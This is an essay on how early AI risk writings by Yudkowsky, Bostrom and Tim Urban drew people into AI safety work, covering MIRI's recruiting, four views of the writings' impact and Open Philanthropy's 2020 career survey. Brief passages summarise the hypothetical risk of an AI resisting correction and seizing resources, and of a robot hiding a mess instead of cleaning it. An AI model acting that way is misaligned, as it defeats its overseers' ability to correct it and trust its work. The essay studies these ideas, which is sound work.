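# Early AI risk writings as a route into AI safety work

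## What was written about AI risk before 2016 and who read it

Between about 2000 and 2015, a small number of authors wrote books, essays and forum posts arguing that advanced artificial intelligence could be catastrophic for humanity. The best known are the Sequences, a long series of blog essays by the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Many people who later took up AI safety research, founded AI companies or worked on AI policy say that such texts drew them in. People disagree about how much credit the texts deserve. Some in the field value them mostly for the people they attracted, others for their ideas. Those people might have taken up the same work without the texts, and some of them may have made matters worse by speeding up AI development.

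### From mailing lists to a bestseller

In 2000, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Yudkowsky had met Brian Atkins on the Extropy chat list, an email list for enthusiasts of future technology, and the institute found its first readers there and on SL4, a list Yudkowsky ran. MIRI (2024) wrote that the founders at first wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what researchers now call alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. He had already begun working on this problem in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), where he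 asked whether a human-equivalent or superhuman mind would act benevolently and described designs meant to ensure that it did.

Yudkowsky's audience grew when he moved to blogging. In November 2006 he and the economist Robin Hanson became the main writers on a new group blog, Overcoming Bias. The essays he wrote there and on its successor, LessWrong, between 2006 and 2009 are called the Sequences because about half of them form themed series, according to the Alignment Forum's *Original Sequences* page. Most are about human reasoning (biases, probability, how to change one's mind), with AI as a recurring example and sometimes the main subject. In March 2009, according to the EA Forum's entry on LessWrong, Yudkowsky used the essays as the initial content for the site, a community blog where readers could post, comment and vote. The essays came out as an ebook in 2015.

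Comment threads give some idea of who was reading. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, and Stuart Armstrong, later a safety researcher at Oxford, both commented on Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). Their comments are evidence only that they read it. Legg already knew the topic, having finished a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence that same year.

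From 2010 to 2015 Yudkowsky also published a serial novel online, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), in which Harry, whose adoptive father is a scientist, investigates magic by experiment. AI barely appears in it. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science journalist John Horgan asked him why he wrote fiction. Yudkowsky replied that nonfiction conveys knowledge and fiction conveys experience. He said he could explain a theorem of probability with diagrams, but to let readers feel what it is like to reason with it, he had to write a character doing so.

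Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was a bestseller by a philosopher, published by Oxford University Press with endnotes, and a professor or an executive could cite it without embarrassment. In January 2015 Tim Urban retold much of its argument on his popular blog, Wait But Why, in two very long posts with stick-figure drawings, for people who would not have read the book. In Urban's central story, a start-up builds a machine to write friendly notes in neat handwriting. The machine grows more capable but keeps the same goal, and it continues writing notes after killing everyone.

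### The argument the texts shared

The story summarizes an argument that all these authors make. An AI system could become more capable than people at most things, including planning, persuasion and designing further AI systems. Being more capable does not give a system good aims, so it will pursue whatever goal its makers actually gave it. That may not be the goal they intended, because people are bad at specifying what they want. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and controls more resources, so a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal would tend to resist correction and take things that people need to live.

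Even sympathetic readers did not accept all of this. On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, met three members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. The three were Holden Karnofsky, who co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science student at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist at Stanford and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that tiles the universe with smiling faces because it maximises their number instead of human happiness. According to MIRI's summary of the disagreements (2014), Steinhardt and Amodei thought this whole class of failures implausible.

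In Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), the disagreement was partly about testing. Steinhardt doubted that a system whose policies had worked ten thousand times would suddenly choose something terrible. Yudkowsky answered that ten thousand runs in simulation and one in the real world are not draws from the same distribution, and that a system that becomes superintelligent changes conditions that no earlier trial had varied. Karnofsky accepted that the problem was extremely hard, and for that reason wanted to leave the hardest parts until more advanced AI tools could help. Yudkowsky feared that there might be no time left by then. The early writings could therefore convince a reader that the subject was important without convincing them about how AI would fail or what to do about it.

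### How few people worked on it

Very few people were working on the problem. In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed staff of the Singularity Institute, and the notes (Karnofsky, 2011) list four full-time employees, including the chief operating officer. A handful of fellows and researchers received room and board, and some also got $1,500 a month. The organisation spent about $500,000 a year, half of which came from the investor Peter Thiel.

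The Singularity Institute was nearly alone in working on AI risk, though Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. When the Singularity Institute (2010) advertised for visitors on LessWrong, it called the total number of people tackling the problem "frighteningly small" and used this as a selling point, because one more person might make the difference. Three years later, Amodei remarked that an established academic field has fifty really good people and this one did not, and Yudkowsky immediately agreed. This was a rough figure, but no one present thought it was too low.

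A few dozen new people could greatly change a field of that size, so a reader might reasonably ask whether the authors were trying to recruit them.

### Recruiting as an aim

Yudkowsky and his institute said at the time that they were trying to recruit people. In an essay collected in *Rationality*, the book of the Sequences, Yudkowsky wrote that after "years of bogging down" he had turned to "the job of creating rationalists", meaning people practised in clear thinking. He did not expect all of them to join him. He argued that many causes would gain from having more such people, and that no cause should try to capture all the value it creates. He even advised against telling readers that one's own project was the best use of their money, and preferred to present it as a cool thing they could do. The Sequences were thus meant to recruit indirectly, by increasing the number of people able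 to take a strange argument seriously, some of whom would then take up AI.

In a later account of its own history, MIRI says its primary focus from about 2006 to 2012 was establishing communities and fields of inquiry concerned with existential risk and general problem-solving, such as the rationalist community, and that its main research period began in 2013. The account looks back over two decades and may make the past neater than it was, but older documents agree with it. In Karnofsky's 2011 notes, the staff listed "Evangelism" as one of their broad activities, alongside theory and academic publishing, and explained it as getting more people interested and preparing the ground for a team that would one day build a safe AI. Muehlhauser, introducing himself to Reddit users, called the organisation a maths research institute "plus an advocacy group".

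Muehlhauser set out the most detailed plan in June 2012, in the LessWrong post *Reaching young math/compsci talent*. He explained that the institute needed people who could invent new mathematics and was looking for them among the young, whom he considered more open to radical ideas, less entrenched in careers and better at original maths. Commenters disputed the last point at length. Muehlhauser called HPMOR "one of the best tools we have" because, he said, a surprisingly large proportion of people in maths and computer science departments read it, though he gave no number. The institute was considering printing HPMOR's opening chapters cheaply in Taiwan and sending them to leading departments. It also planned to mail *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 essay collection that Bostrom co-edited, to lists of bright students. One reader warned that this would look like spam and make the institute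 seem cranky.

Another project on the list was SPARC, a free summer programme on rationality for mathematically gifted high-school students, at a cost of roughly $30,000. It was meant to draw talented teenagers toward effective altruism in general, and would hold no classes on extinction risk. A commenter asked what SPARC offered that existing maths camps did not, and part of the reply was that those camps "don't put these young students into contact with us".

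Bostrom's case is less clear-cut. He wrote *Superintelligence* to analyze a problem, and most of the book does that. Its last chapter calls for building a capable base of supporters who take the future seriously, so he had some interest in who took up the problem, but the book has nothing like Muehlhauser's list of tactics. Urban was a blogger explaining something that had astonished him.

### From reader to worker

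Readers of the Sequences who wanted to do more could get involved fairly easily. The essays had open comment threads, and regular commenters on LessWrong gained a reputation and made acquaintances, whom they could also meet at local meetups. From June 2009 the Singularity Institute ran a Visiting Fellows programme and advertised it on the forum. Fellows came for anything from a week to three months, with flights, room and board paid. Applicants emailed a CV and a few sentences of explanation. The institute asked for people with start-up experience, people who won maths competitions and people whose minds differed from "the usual LW mold", and told those who were hesitant to apply anyway. Many readers commented "email sent" under the post, and others upvoted them, partly as encouragement. One commenter who had attended the summer before reported having only guessed at what work on existential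 risk and AI involved, and leaving with a real understanding of it.

People who weren't ready to travel could volunteer. The Singularity Institute's *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns* listed projects including forecasting AI progress and writing papers to start academic literatures on questions such as how quickly an AI might become more powerful.

By 2013 the steps into AI safety work had become more formal. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a spin-off, ran rationality training, and Yudkowsky wanted it to take over as much of community growth as possible while MIRI held research workshops. A workshop in November 2012 had produced a piece of work in mathematical logic, and by the next autumn one participant, Paul Christiano, was presenting it at Harvard and writing it up for a journal. Muehlhauser was starting a reading group on the draft of *Superintelligence*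 and bringing in workshop participants, so that people who had come for the mathematics would also think about strategy. These steps led to a small number of jobs, with salaries in Karnofsky's notes ranging from $36,000 to $80,000.

Muehlhauser had used the word "pipeline" for this in 2012. He wanted a network of mathematically able people who would talk with promising students, so that each interested student would have a "next person" to talk to. In his comment section, a 20-year-old in the second year of a maths degree wrote that he already accepted the case for reducing AI risk and would like to work as a researcher, but had nothing to show for himself and did not know what to study. The reply gave him a staff member's email address. These documents show that the route existed, but no one seems to have recorded how many readers started on it or how many dropped out at each stage.

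### Why 2016 is the dividing line

Until about 2015 this was almost the only route, but others then opened quickly. The Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, made its first research grants in 2015 with money from Elon Musk. DeepMind and OpenAI, which launched in December 2015, built up safety teams. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, made AI risk a priority in 2016. In June of that year Amodei, Steinhardt and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which used a cleaning robot as its running example and discussed how to stop it from knocking over a vase in its hurry or hiding a mess instead of cleaning it up. Amodei and Steinhardt had found the smiling-faces scenario implausible, but the paper described milder versions of it in the language of machine learning.

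After 2016, a student could learn about AI risk from an ordinary technical paper and apply to a laboratory without ever opening LessWrong. People still read the older texts. According to *Read The Sequences*, a post written to persuade newer effective altruists to try the Sequences, lots of people doing valuable work in the movement first became interested through them and HPMOR. But it is harder to single out the early writings as the reason someone entered the field after 2016.

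### Recruitment and technical content

A text can inform readers that a problem exists. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, told Karnofsky that the institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention and that this was by far its most important contribution (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). A text can also persuade readers, which takes longer. Tallinn spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal, found none and became a donor. Finally, a text can bring people together, which matters because a reader who already believes the argument might do nothing until there are others to work with. Yudkowsky hoped that if supporters of scattered causes all came to think of themselves as rationalists, there would be a better chance of finding "ten of us in any given city".

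Recruitment means any of these effects when it moves someone toward working on AI risk as a researcher, funder or policy adviser, whether or not the author intended it. Technical content means the definitions, theorems, arguments and research problems that researchers can use equally well however they came to the field.

MIRI's leaders knew that describing a technical problem could also attract researchers to it. Muehlhauser's 2012 list of projects included a document setting out open problems in Friendly AI, so that even mathematicians who thought AI risk unimportant would see "sexy, interesting problems" to work on. A year later he told Karnofsky's group that technical research attracted the most able thinkers more easily than strategy research did, and that academics paid more attention to it. The clearest example is the Löbian obstacle, a problem from mathematical logic about how a system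 could trust the reasoning of a successor as powerful as itself. Yudkowsky valued it because it was "crisp and mathy" and other people could start working on it, though he did not think it was a big obstacle to building AI and accepted that it might never arise in practice. Amodei thought the effort to formalise problems was misplaced, since academics would do this themselves once someone had explained in plain English what a problem was and why it mattered, but Yudkowsky expected to have to solve at least half of a problem before anyone else would take it up.

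## Four views of what the early writings achieved

People hold roughly four views of what the early writings achieved. Some think their main achievement was bringing people in. Others think it was the ideas, which then attracted the people. Sceptics doubt that the texts changed much, because they think progress in AI would have drawn the same people, or others like them, within a few years. Critics think the texts did harm by drawing talent, money and ambition into building the technology they warned about. Few of these people spell out their premises, and some of the clearest statements are about outreach in general or Yudkowsky personally, rather than the texts.

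The four views mostly agree on where the field came from. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a Transformer article about where safety research takes place, traces modern alignment research to Yudkowsky's work. A sceptic can accept this history and still think somebody else would have started the field.

### Recruitment was the main return

1. Someone who brings an equally able person into the field for a whole career adds about as much as they could by working in it themselves.
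2. Cheap, deliberate efforts can change what people do for a living.
3. The early writings did this at very low cost per reader, and reached many readers before they had settled on a career.
4. The authors' own research was worth less than the work of the people they brought in.
5. So most of the value of the early writings lies in those people.

The first premise is often called the multiplier argument. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya argues that someone who spends a little time getting an equally talented friend into the work for life nearly doubles their own lifetime impact. Asya makes grants at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), on a team that tries to increase the number of talented people working to prevent global catastrophes. The team gave away over $150 million in 2025. In 2021 she split her time between this team and technical safety grants,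 and she later joined the team full-time because she thought it was several times more impactful, perhaps ten times. She thinks the technical opportunities have improved a lot since then.

A hypothetical example shows why the argument is attractive. Suppose an author gives up two years of a forty-year research career to write. The writing makes up for the lost research once it brings in one person whose career is worth a twentieth of the author's. If it brings in ten people as able as the author, the gain is two hundred times the loss, even if thousands of other readers lose interest. But the calculation counts only people who would otherwise have stayed away, and it assumes that their work was good.

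MIRI's leaders later concluded that their main research plans had not worked, which gives the fourth premise some support. The third is harder to defend, because Asya's evidence is about recruiting today, most of it through courses, workshops and student groups. She thinks written work has to be exceptionally good to change careers, but a programme or event does not. She guesses that people who have only read about a subject online tend to engage with it in a detached way, and that meeting others at the same stage makes them take a career change seriously. If she is right, people who only read a text often become interested but do nothing, and part of the credit for the careers that followed the Sequences and *Superintelligence* belongs to later fellowships and workshops.

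Asya also admits that she has no rigorous way to compare recruiting with direct work, which can itself attract people by showing that there is something important to do. She asked Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit that does technical safety research. He thought that getting people to think through the issues around advanced AI had historically gone well and had probably left the field in a much better position. But he found it very unclear whether Redwood or MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with research mentors, had done more to increase safety research, though MATS looked at least competitive. A confident ranking of the Sequences against MIRI's mathematics therefore deserves some suspicion, since even an insider can't rank two recent organisations whose work he knows well.

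No one seems to have published a full version of this argument about the early writings themselves, but people make the claim in passing in forum discussions. One person described LessWrong as Yudkowsky's very successful strategy for bringing more people into alignment research. Muehlhauser's 2012 plans relied on the first three premises, but he would have rejected the fourth because he was recruiting for MIRI's own research. If recruitment was the main benefit, his plans succeeded at something other than their purpose.

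### The ideas were the return

1. Before 2016, AI safety offered little money, prestige or security, so people had few reasons to take it up unless they found the arguments convincing.
2. Many of those who took it up were good at judging arguments and had looked for flaws in these.
3. When a good argument persuades someone, what that person goes on to do is an effect of the argument.
4. The same ideas then shaped which problems the newcomers worked on and how they reasoned about them.
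5. So nobody can credit the texts with recruitment and leave their content out of the account.

*Read The Sequences* gives a short version of this view. It reports that some newer effective altruists, often people who had joined through a university group, dismissed rationalist material as weird or unimportant. It replies that this material had drawn people in "for good reason", which is a claim about the material's quality as well as its role in recruitment.

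A longer defence appears in *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, a discussion with the technology reporter Cade Metz. Metz had compared belief in the singularity, the idea that machine intelligence will one day far surpass ours, to religion. He was amazed that Yudkowsky had set out in the early 2000s to create a community alert to the dangers of AI and had succeeded. The reply was that religion did not explain what was going on in these people's heads, and that a reporter telling the story of the people behind DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would first have to understand the ideas well enough to see why they had affected those people as they did.

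Neither source reaches the conclusion, so no one clearly holds the complete argument in public either. Some defenders add that the early writers' insistence on careful reasoning kept the field from chasing whatever was popular or agreeing with its allies to avoid conflict. Others reply that the essays may have attracted people who already reasoned carefully, and that most subcultures think they are unusually virtuous.

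A more serious difficulty is that bad arguments also attract able people. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, compares the movement around AI risk to early Christianity, Marxism and 1970s environmentalism. In each, he writes, the leading thinkers were careful to say that they did not know when the great change would come, while their followers expected it soon. He adds that such patterns do not settle whether any of these beliefs is true. But the comparison shows that a movement can attract clever and devoted people whatever the quality of its reasoning, so anyone who says that people came because the arguments were good has to show separately that they were good.

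HPMOR, which Muehlhauser valued for recruiting although it has little to do with AI, also fits this view poorly. A defender can fairly answer that it taught readers how to weigh evidence, which is itself an idea, but if everything a reader enjoyed counts as content, no observation could count against the claim. Tim Urban's blog posts are a better test because they took most of their argument from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. For anyone who came to AI safety through the posts and would never have opened the book, the argument may have been necessary, but it wasn't enough without the jokes and stick figures.

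### The effect was small

1. AI improved quickly in the 2010s because of faster chips, more data and better methods, and would have done so without the early writings.
2. Once machines could do impressive things, many people would have begun to worry about much more capable ones.
3. Those who became safety researchers were mostly technically able and curious about AI, so they were among the likeliest to notice. If some of them had not, others as good would have.
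4. AI companies would have paid for much of the safety work anyway, because customers want products that are reliable and that someone understands.
5. So the early writings brought forward by a few years people and work that were already on the way.

No prominent author has defended this view in full. Parts of it come up in online discussions among effective altruists, usually from people who doubt that the AI safety movement as a whole has changed much. Some of them admit they know little about the research. David Manheim thinks that without early advocates, the technology would have arrived with less attention to safety.

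Sceptics argue that films and a machine that writes fluent essays would have been enough to draw people into AI safety work without the early writings. They point out that the fear of a hostile machine intelligence is old. *2001: A Space Odyssey* came out in 1968, *The Terminator* in 1984 and *The Matrix* in 1999, and every politician who now worries about AI grew up with such films. But an enormous number of people had seen *The Terminator* by 2011, when hardly anyone was working on the problem. Films made the fear familiar without giving anyone a research question or a place to apply. The small number of people working on the problem in 2011 doesn't refute the sceptics, though, because no machine could write fluent essays then.

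The premise about companies is the weakest of the four. Customers complain about failures they can see, but Yudkowsky worried mainly about failures that earlier tests would not reveal. A company that responds only to complaints would do a lot of useful work on reliability but might not work on the hidden failures until late.

The third premise combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that the same people would have entered the field anyway. Researchers can be asked about this directly, though they may not know. The second is that other people would have done equivalent work. Researchers' own stories are not evidence for or against this, because someone can be sure that a book changed their life and still have taken a job that another person would have done equally well.

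Even if the whole argument is sound, bringing someone in a few years early may have mattered a lot. A text that did this by three years gets credit for three years of work instead of forty, which cuts the return in the earlier example by more than nine tenths. But the field had only a handful of paid workers in those years. The people who joined then chose the first problems and hired the next people, so an early year of work may have mattered much more than a later one.

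### Recruitment backfired

1. A writer who warns that AI could outstrip humanity also tells readers that such a machine is possible and that whoever builds it may become very powerful.
2. Some readers who believe this will want to build it, out of ambition or because they think they would be more careful than their rivals.
3. Making AI more capable has been easier than making it safe, so new money and talent have mostly gone into capability.
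4. Founders and early backers of the leading AI companies took ideas and introductions from the early writers, and the companies then hired from the communities around them.
5. So the early writings increased the danger more than they reduced it.

Of the four views, this one has the clearest public proponent. Landau-Taylor argues in an essay in the magazine *Palladium* that two decades of advocacy brought about "exactly the fate they claim they want to prevent". He likens the advocates to environmentalists who fought nuclear power and got coal plants. He notes that DeepMind's first investor was Peter Thiel, a Singularity Institute donor who met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. He also thinks OpenAI's founders took explicit inspiration from Yudkowsky's arguments about how powerful machine intelligence could be.

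Other sources agree with parts of this. DT Next, an Indian newspaper, reports that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel in 2010, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Alton cites the same remark in *The end is nigh*. Altman may have been teasing, since Yudkowsky wants companies like OpenAI to stop. Still, the remark is a direct statement from a founder, and few claims about a text's influence have that kind of support.

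Landau-Taylor also blames the movement for a "recruiting pipeline" that, he says, finds, inspires and sometimes trains a substantial fraction of the top researchers at all the leading AI companies. Leaders of the movement openly supported this from 2015, when they invited heads of AI companies to speak and recruit at effective altruism conferences, until 2022, when prominent members began to criticise the companies in public. Most of this recruiting was done by conference organisers after the early writings were finished, so the texts are responsible only to the extent that they created the community from which the companies hired.

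He says people saw the danger in advance. In 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, one of them the head of MIRI, why a campaign to raise awareness would help when it might inspire people to speed up the research. He recalls that both already knew the objection and accepted that making things worse was entirely plausible, but neither gave a reason to think the benefits would be greater. This is one man's memory of a conversation twelve years earlier, and it reflects well on him. It is also more relevant to how much the advocates were to blame than to what their writing did.

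Landau-Taylor sees no good reason to expect superintelligent machines soon. He argues that the advocates failed by their own standards. A reader who thinks AI is mostly beneficial could accept every fact in his essay and be grateful to Yudkowsky. Asya, who shares the advocates' fears, grants that recruiting can do harm by misrepresenting the ideas to a wide audience, by alienating people who would have been sympathetic, or by giving power to people who make things worse. Her example of substantial harm from the wider movement is Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive and effective altruist donor who was arrested for fraud. Her best guess is that the good has been much greater than the harm, but she doesn't go through the arguments against that view.

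### Which views can be held together

Those who praise the texts for recruiting people and those who blame them for it agree that they recruited many. They disagree about whether the overall effect was good or bad. They might still agree about the effect of each recruit, such as a reader who became a careful safety researcher or one who started a company that made AI advance faster. In that case, they disagree about how to weigh these effects against each other, and a single founder could outweigh a great many researchers, for better or worse.

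The disagreement over whether the early writings mainly produced recruits or ideas is partly about classification. Two historians could agree on who read what, what persuaded them and what they did next, and still classify the result differently. But they would give a funder different advice. If good ideas attract people, the funder should pay for better research and expect recruits to follow. If recruitment depends mainly on presentation and social contact, the same money should go to writers and workshops.

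One can also admire the ideas and regret the recruitment, since correct ideas can attract people who use them badly. Richard Ngo thinks the early rationalists reasoned about AI with unusual clarity, but his history of alignment research at the labs is largely an account of well-intentioned people speeding up AI.

The view that the early writings had little effect is the hardest to combine with the other views. If it is right, the writings lose most of the credit for recruiting safety researchers, but also most of the blame for inspiring AI companies, since someone else would have founded and funded those too. People are tempted to apply this view only where it helps their side. A defender of the early writers who says that the Sequences brought in the researchers, but that DeepMind and OpenAI would have happened anyway, needs to explain the difference. A reasonable explanation is that building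 powerful AI promised enormous profits, which attract people without the help of philosophical arguments, while safety research had almost no paid jobs. A critic can answer that around 2010 hardly any investor would fund a company that aimed at human-level AI, so an introduction to one who would was very valuable.

A related problem affects the sceptic's claim that AI's own progress made the texts unnecessary. If the texts helped to start DeepMind and OpenAI, they caused some of that progress, so the sceptic can't assume it would have gone on unchanged without them.

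### The questions that divide them

A simple formula shows where the disagreements lie. Let *N* be the number of people who came to AI through the early writings, *r* the fraction of them who would have come anyway, and *v* the average value of what each of the others went on to do, which is negative if they made matters worse. The effect of recruitment is then

*N* × (1 − *r*) × *v*.

Someone who thinks recruitment was the main return believes that *N* is large, *r* is well below one and *v* is positive. The sceptic puts *r* close to one. The critic accepts a large *N* and makes *v* negative. The value of the technical work to people who came by other routes is a separate quantity, *T*, and those who credit the ideas think it is large as well. The formula treats a late arrival as a full replacement, and it hides how unequal the recruits were, so a good estimate of what a typical recruit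 did could still give a poor estimate of *v*. With those cautions, four questions separate the views:

1. **How many people came this way?** A count has to distinguish people who read the texts from people whom the texts moved, and to allow for those who had friends, teachers or conferences pushing them in the same direction.
2. **Would they have come anyway?** If so, it matters how much later, and whether others would have filled their places in the meantime. The texts may also have put some people off, whom a count of recruits would miss.
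3. **What did they do next?** Some went into safety research, some into building more powerful systems, and some into jobs at AI companies where the two are hard to tell apart.
4. **What was the technical work worth alone?** The test is whether researchers who never cared about LessWrong or MIRI have found the early definitions, theorems and problems useful.

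## What surveys show about how people entered the field

A few surveys help show how many people came to AI safety through the early writings. In the most detailed, Open Philanthropy asked 217 people in late 2020 what had led them toward work on humanity's long-run future. The works of Bostrom and Yudkowsky were among the strongest influences they reported, level with whole organisations. Yet written works of every kind and date made up only about 6% of the things they listed as having mattered most.

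### Who took the survey

Open Philanthropy wanted to know which projects to fund to bring more people into longtermist work, meaning work chosen for its effect on the long-run future. It asked well-connected advisers in fields such as AI safety research, biosecurity and community-building to name people whose careers they expected to do a lot of good. The test was whether the adviser would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to stop the person from being magically barred from the field. Advisers also had to favour people whose promise had become clear only since the middle of 2017.

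Open Philanthropy invited 242 people to take a survey and offered each $200 to keep or donate. About 90% responded, which is very high for a survey that probably took most people three hours.

Not all of the respondents worked on AI. Eli Rose ran the survey with a colleague, Claire Zabel, and sorted the respondents by the work they seemed likely to do. In Rose (2021), *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, the groups include technical AI work, AI policy, other AI jobs, broader government policy, research on priorities, and efforts to expand the movement itself. A large group had no clear plans, partly because many respondents were young. About 15% had a serious interest in more than one area, and Rose often found their placement arguable. Of all respondents, 39% had a doctorate or were working on one, and 61% had studied at one of the world's top fifteen universities. The results therefore describe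 promising and mostly young longtermists, a group that includes many safety researchers but also people who study pandemics.

### Four measures of influence

Open Philanthropy's survey began with open-ended questions. Respondents listed whatever had, since the age of eleven, made them likely to do more good than people of similar background and ability, then chose the four factors that had mattered most. Answers could include a parent, a character trait or a book. Later in the form, respondents saw a list of 34 "influences" connected with effective altruism (organisations, written works, and meeting places such as forums and local groups) and rated each one.

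Open Philanthropy drew four measures from the answers:

| Measure | What it counts | Had respondents seen the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Top factors | The four things each person thought had mattered most | No |
| Mentions | How many people brought something up at all in their open answers | No |
| Impact points | Ratings of all 34 influences, from very harmful to very helpful | Yes |
| Top influences | The three listed influences that had helped each person most | Yes |

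An influence earned 1 impact point from each person it had slightly helped, 3 from each person it had helped and 10 from each person it had helped a lot. It lost points on the same scale for hindering people. Respondents could give each of the two most extreme ratings only three times. If they gave the same influence more than one rating, Open Philanthropy took the average. For example, a forum that had slightly hindered someone (−1) and also helped them (+3) received (−1 + 3)/2 = 1 point. An influence's score was its share of all the points that respondents gave.

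The choice of 1, 3 and 10 affects the result. A book that changed one reader's life scores the same as a book that slightly helped ten readers. Someone who thinks a changed career is worth far more than ten small benefits would want a steeper scale.

Open Philanthropy also calculated a second version of each measure, weighting respondents by how much good a group of advisers guessed their careers would do. Open Philanthropy stressed that the weights were guesses and kept them private. Weighting moderately changed the results, including the order of the top factors. OpenAI did much better in the weighted results because its employees, several of whom would soon leave to found Anthropic, tended to have high weights and to think well of their employer. The weighted results thus depend on the funder's opinion, in 2020, of whose work was valuable.

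The four measures often produced different rankings. Local effective altruism groups came first or joint first when people answered from memory, but fourth or seventh when they worked from the list. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second with the list and thirteenth or fifteenth without it. Rose looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about a fifth had contradicted themselves by naming one organisation, text or meeting place among their top factors, then preferring a different one once they saw the list. A list can remind people of something important they had forgotten, but it can also lead them to answer an easier question, such as whether they like the organisation. Open Philanthropy saw no way to settle which effect was larger and recommended giving the four measures about equal weight, so a text's high ranking on all four is stronger evidence than a high ranking on any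 one.

### Where the early writings ranked

The early writings did very well by that standard. Rose lists seven influences that scored strongly on several measures. Four are organisations or groups: 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice; the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences; local and university groups; and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. The other three are the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Peter Singer, a moral philosopher best known for his arguments about global poverty and the treatment of animals.

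LessWrong, OpenAI and the Center for Applied Rationality formed a second tier, which did as well as the first seven influences on some measures and worse on others. Open Philanthropy had asked respondents to keep LessWrong separate from Yudkowsky's writing, so the Sequences counted under his name. The site and the essays should rank higher together than either does alone. Influences associated with the rationalists drew more negative reactions than the others, even where their overall score was high.

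This is the best survey evidence for the view that recruitment was a major benefit of the early writings. Respondents reported that a few authors had influenced them as much as organisations with staff and budgets. Open Philanthropy did not adjust for the cost of each influence, and doing so would probably favour the texts.

Still, no influence received more than 10% of the impact points. The best performers got about forty times as many points as the worst, with many others in between. Before the survey, Open Philanthropy had thought it plausible that a few efforts had done over a hundred times as much as the rest. The early writings were among several strong influences on this group, and the results don't suggest that any one book or blog was the main reason these people entered the field.

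Singer was also in the top group, although he was not writing about AI. Respondents who credited him therefore came to longtermist work by a route that did not begin with a text about AI. Many of them presumably joined effective altruism to help the poor or animals and changed their minds later. By then the movement had taken up AI risk, partly because of writers like Bostrom. If *Superintelligence* changed what an organisation told its members, and this changed a member's career, the member might well credit only the organisation.

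Open Philanthropy asked what had increased people's expected positive impact on the world, which is broader than asking what had brought them into the field. A respondent who entered the field because of a friend could still have credited the Sequences with teaching them to reason about evidence. People who value the early writings for recruitment and people who value them for their ideas can therefore both cite the high scores, so the scores can't settle the disagreement between them.

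### How much of the credit went to texts

Rose reports that organisations got 60–70% of the credit among the 34 listed influences, written works 20–30%, and groups and discussion sites 10–20%. The list left out individual people, but when respondents chose their top factors without it, many named someone who had talked to them, advised them or introduced them to others. With these people included, organisations had about 40% of the credit, named people 30%, written works 15%, and groups and sites 10%. These figures are less secure than the first set because they come from a single measure, but they show how easily a list of books and organisations can hide the influence of friends and mentors.

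Even 15% is a share of only part of the answers. The respondents gave 867 top factors in all, and Open Philanthropy could match only about 38% of them to a particular person, organisation, text or meeting place. The rest were things like a supportive family, an open mind, medical school or "my mom", along with vaguer answers such as "EA community". Multiplying these two percentages gives a rough estimate of the share of texts among all 867 answers:

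0.38 × 0.15 ≈ 0.06.

Texts of all dates thus made up about 6% of everything people listed, or roughly 50 of 867 answers. As a check, the same method gives about 11% for named people, close to the 12% that Open Philanthropy reported. If each of the 50 answers came from a different person, a little under a quarter of respondents put a text among the four most important things in their lives. The 6% also includes Singer's books and anything written after 2015, so early AI writings account for only some of it.

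It is easy to read too much into this number, though a sceptic could reasonably quote it. A loving mother may explain why someone wants to do good and can, but not why that person works on AI. About half of the 867 answers had some connection with effective altruism or related ideas. Texts made up about an eighth of that half, which is probably a fairer comparison. Some of the vague answers may also involve a text. Open Philanthropy could not match "conversations about AI", for example, to anything specific, and some of those conversations were probably about something one of the speakers had read.

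### How people first met the ideas

Open Philanthropy looked separately at first exposure, because people may hear of a subject in one place and become convinced of it in another. Rose read each respondent's account of how they first encountered effective altruism or related ideas, most often rationality or Bostrom's work on existential risk, and labelled the source. The median year of first exposure was 2015, and the median age at the time was 20.

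The most common source was a personal contact, such as a friend, partner or relative. Personal contacts played some part in 79 of the 217 cases (36%) and a central part in about 26%. No individual had introduced more than two respondents, so nobody in this group stood out as especially good at introducing people to the field.

The gap between 36% and 26% comes from a judgement about who or what deserves the credit. If someone read all of HPMOR after a friend mentioned it in passing, and then started spending their evenings on LessWrong, Rose counted HPMOR as the introduction, because anyone could have made the recommendation but no other book could have taken HPMOR's place. Rose admitted that this rule might be inconsistent with the rest of the analysis, which did not try to measure whether a source was replaceable. Without the rule, friends would have received more of the credit and texts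 less.

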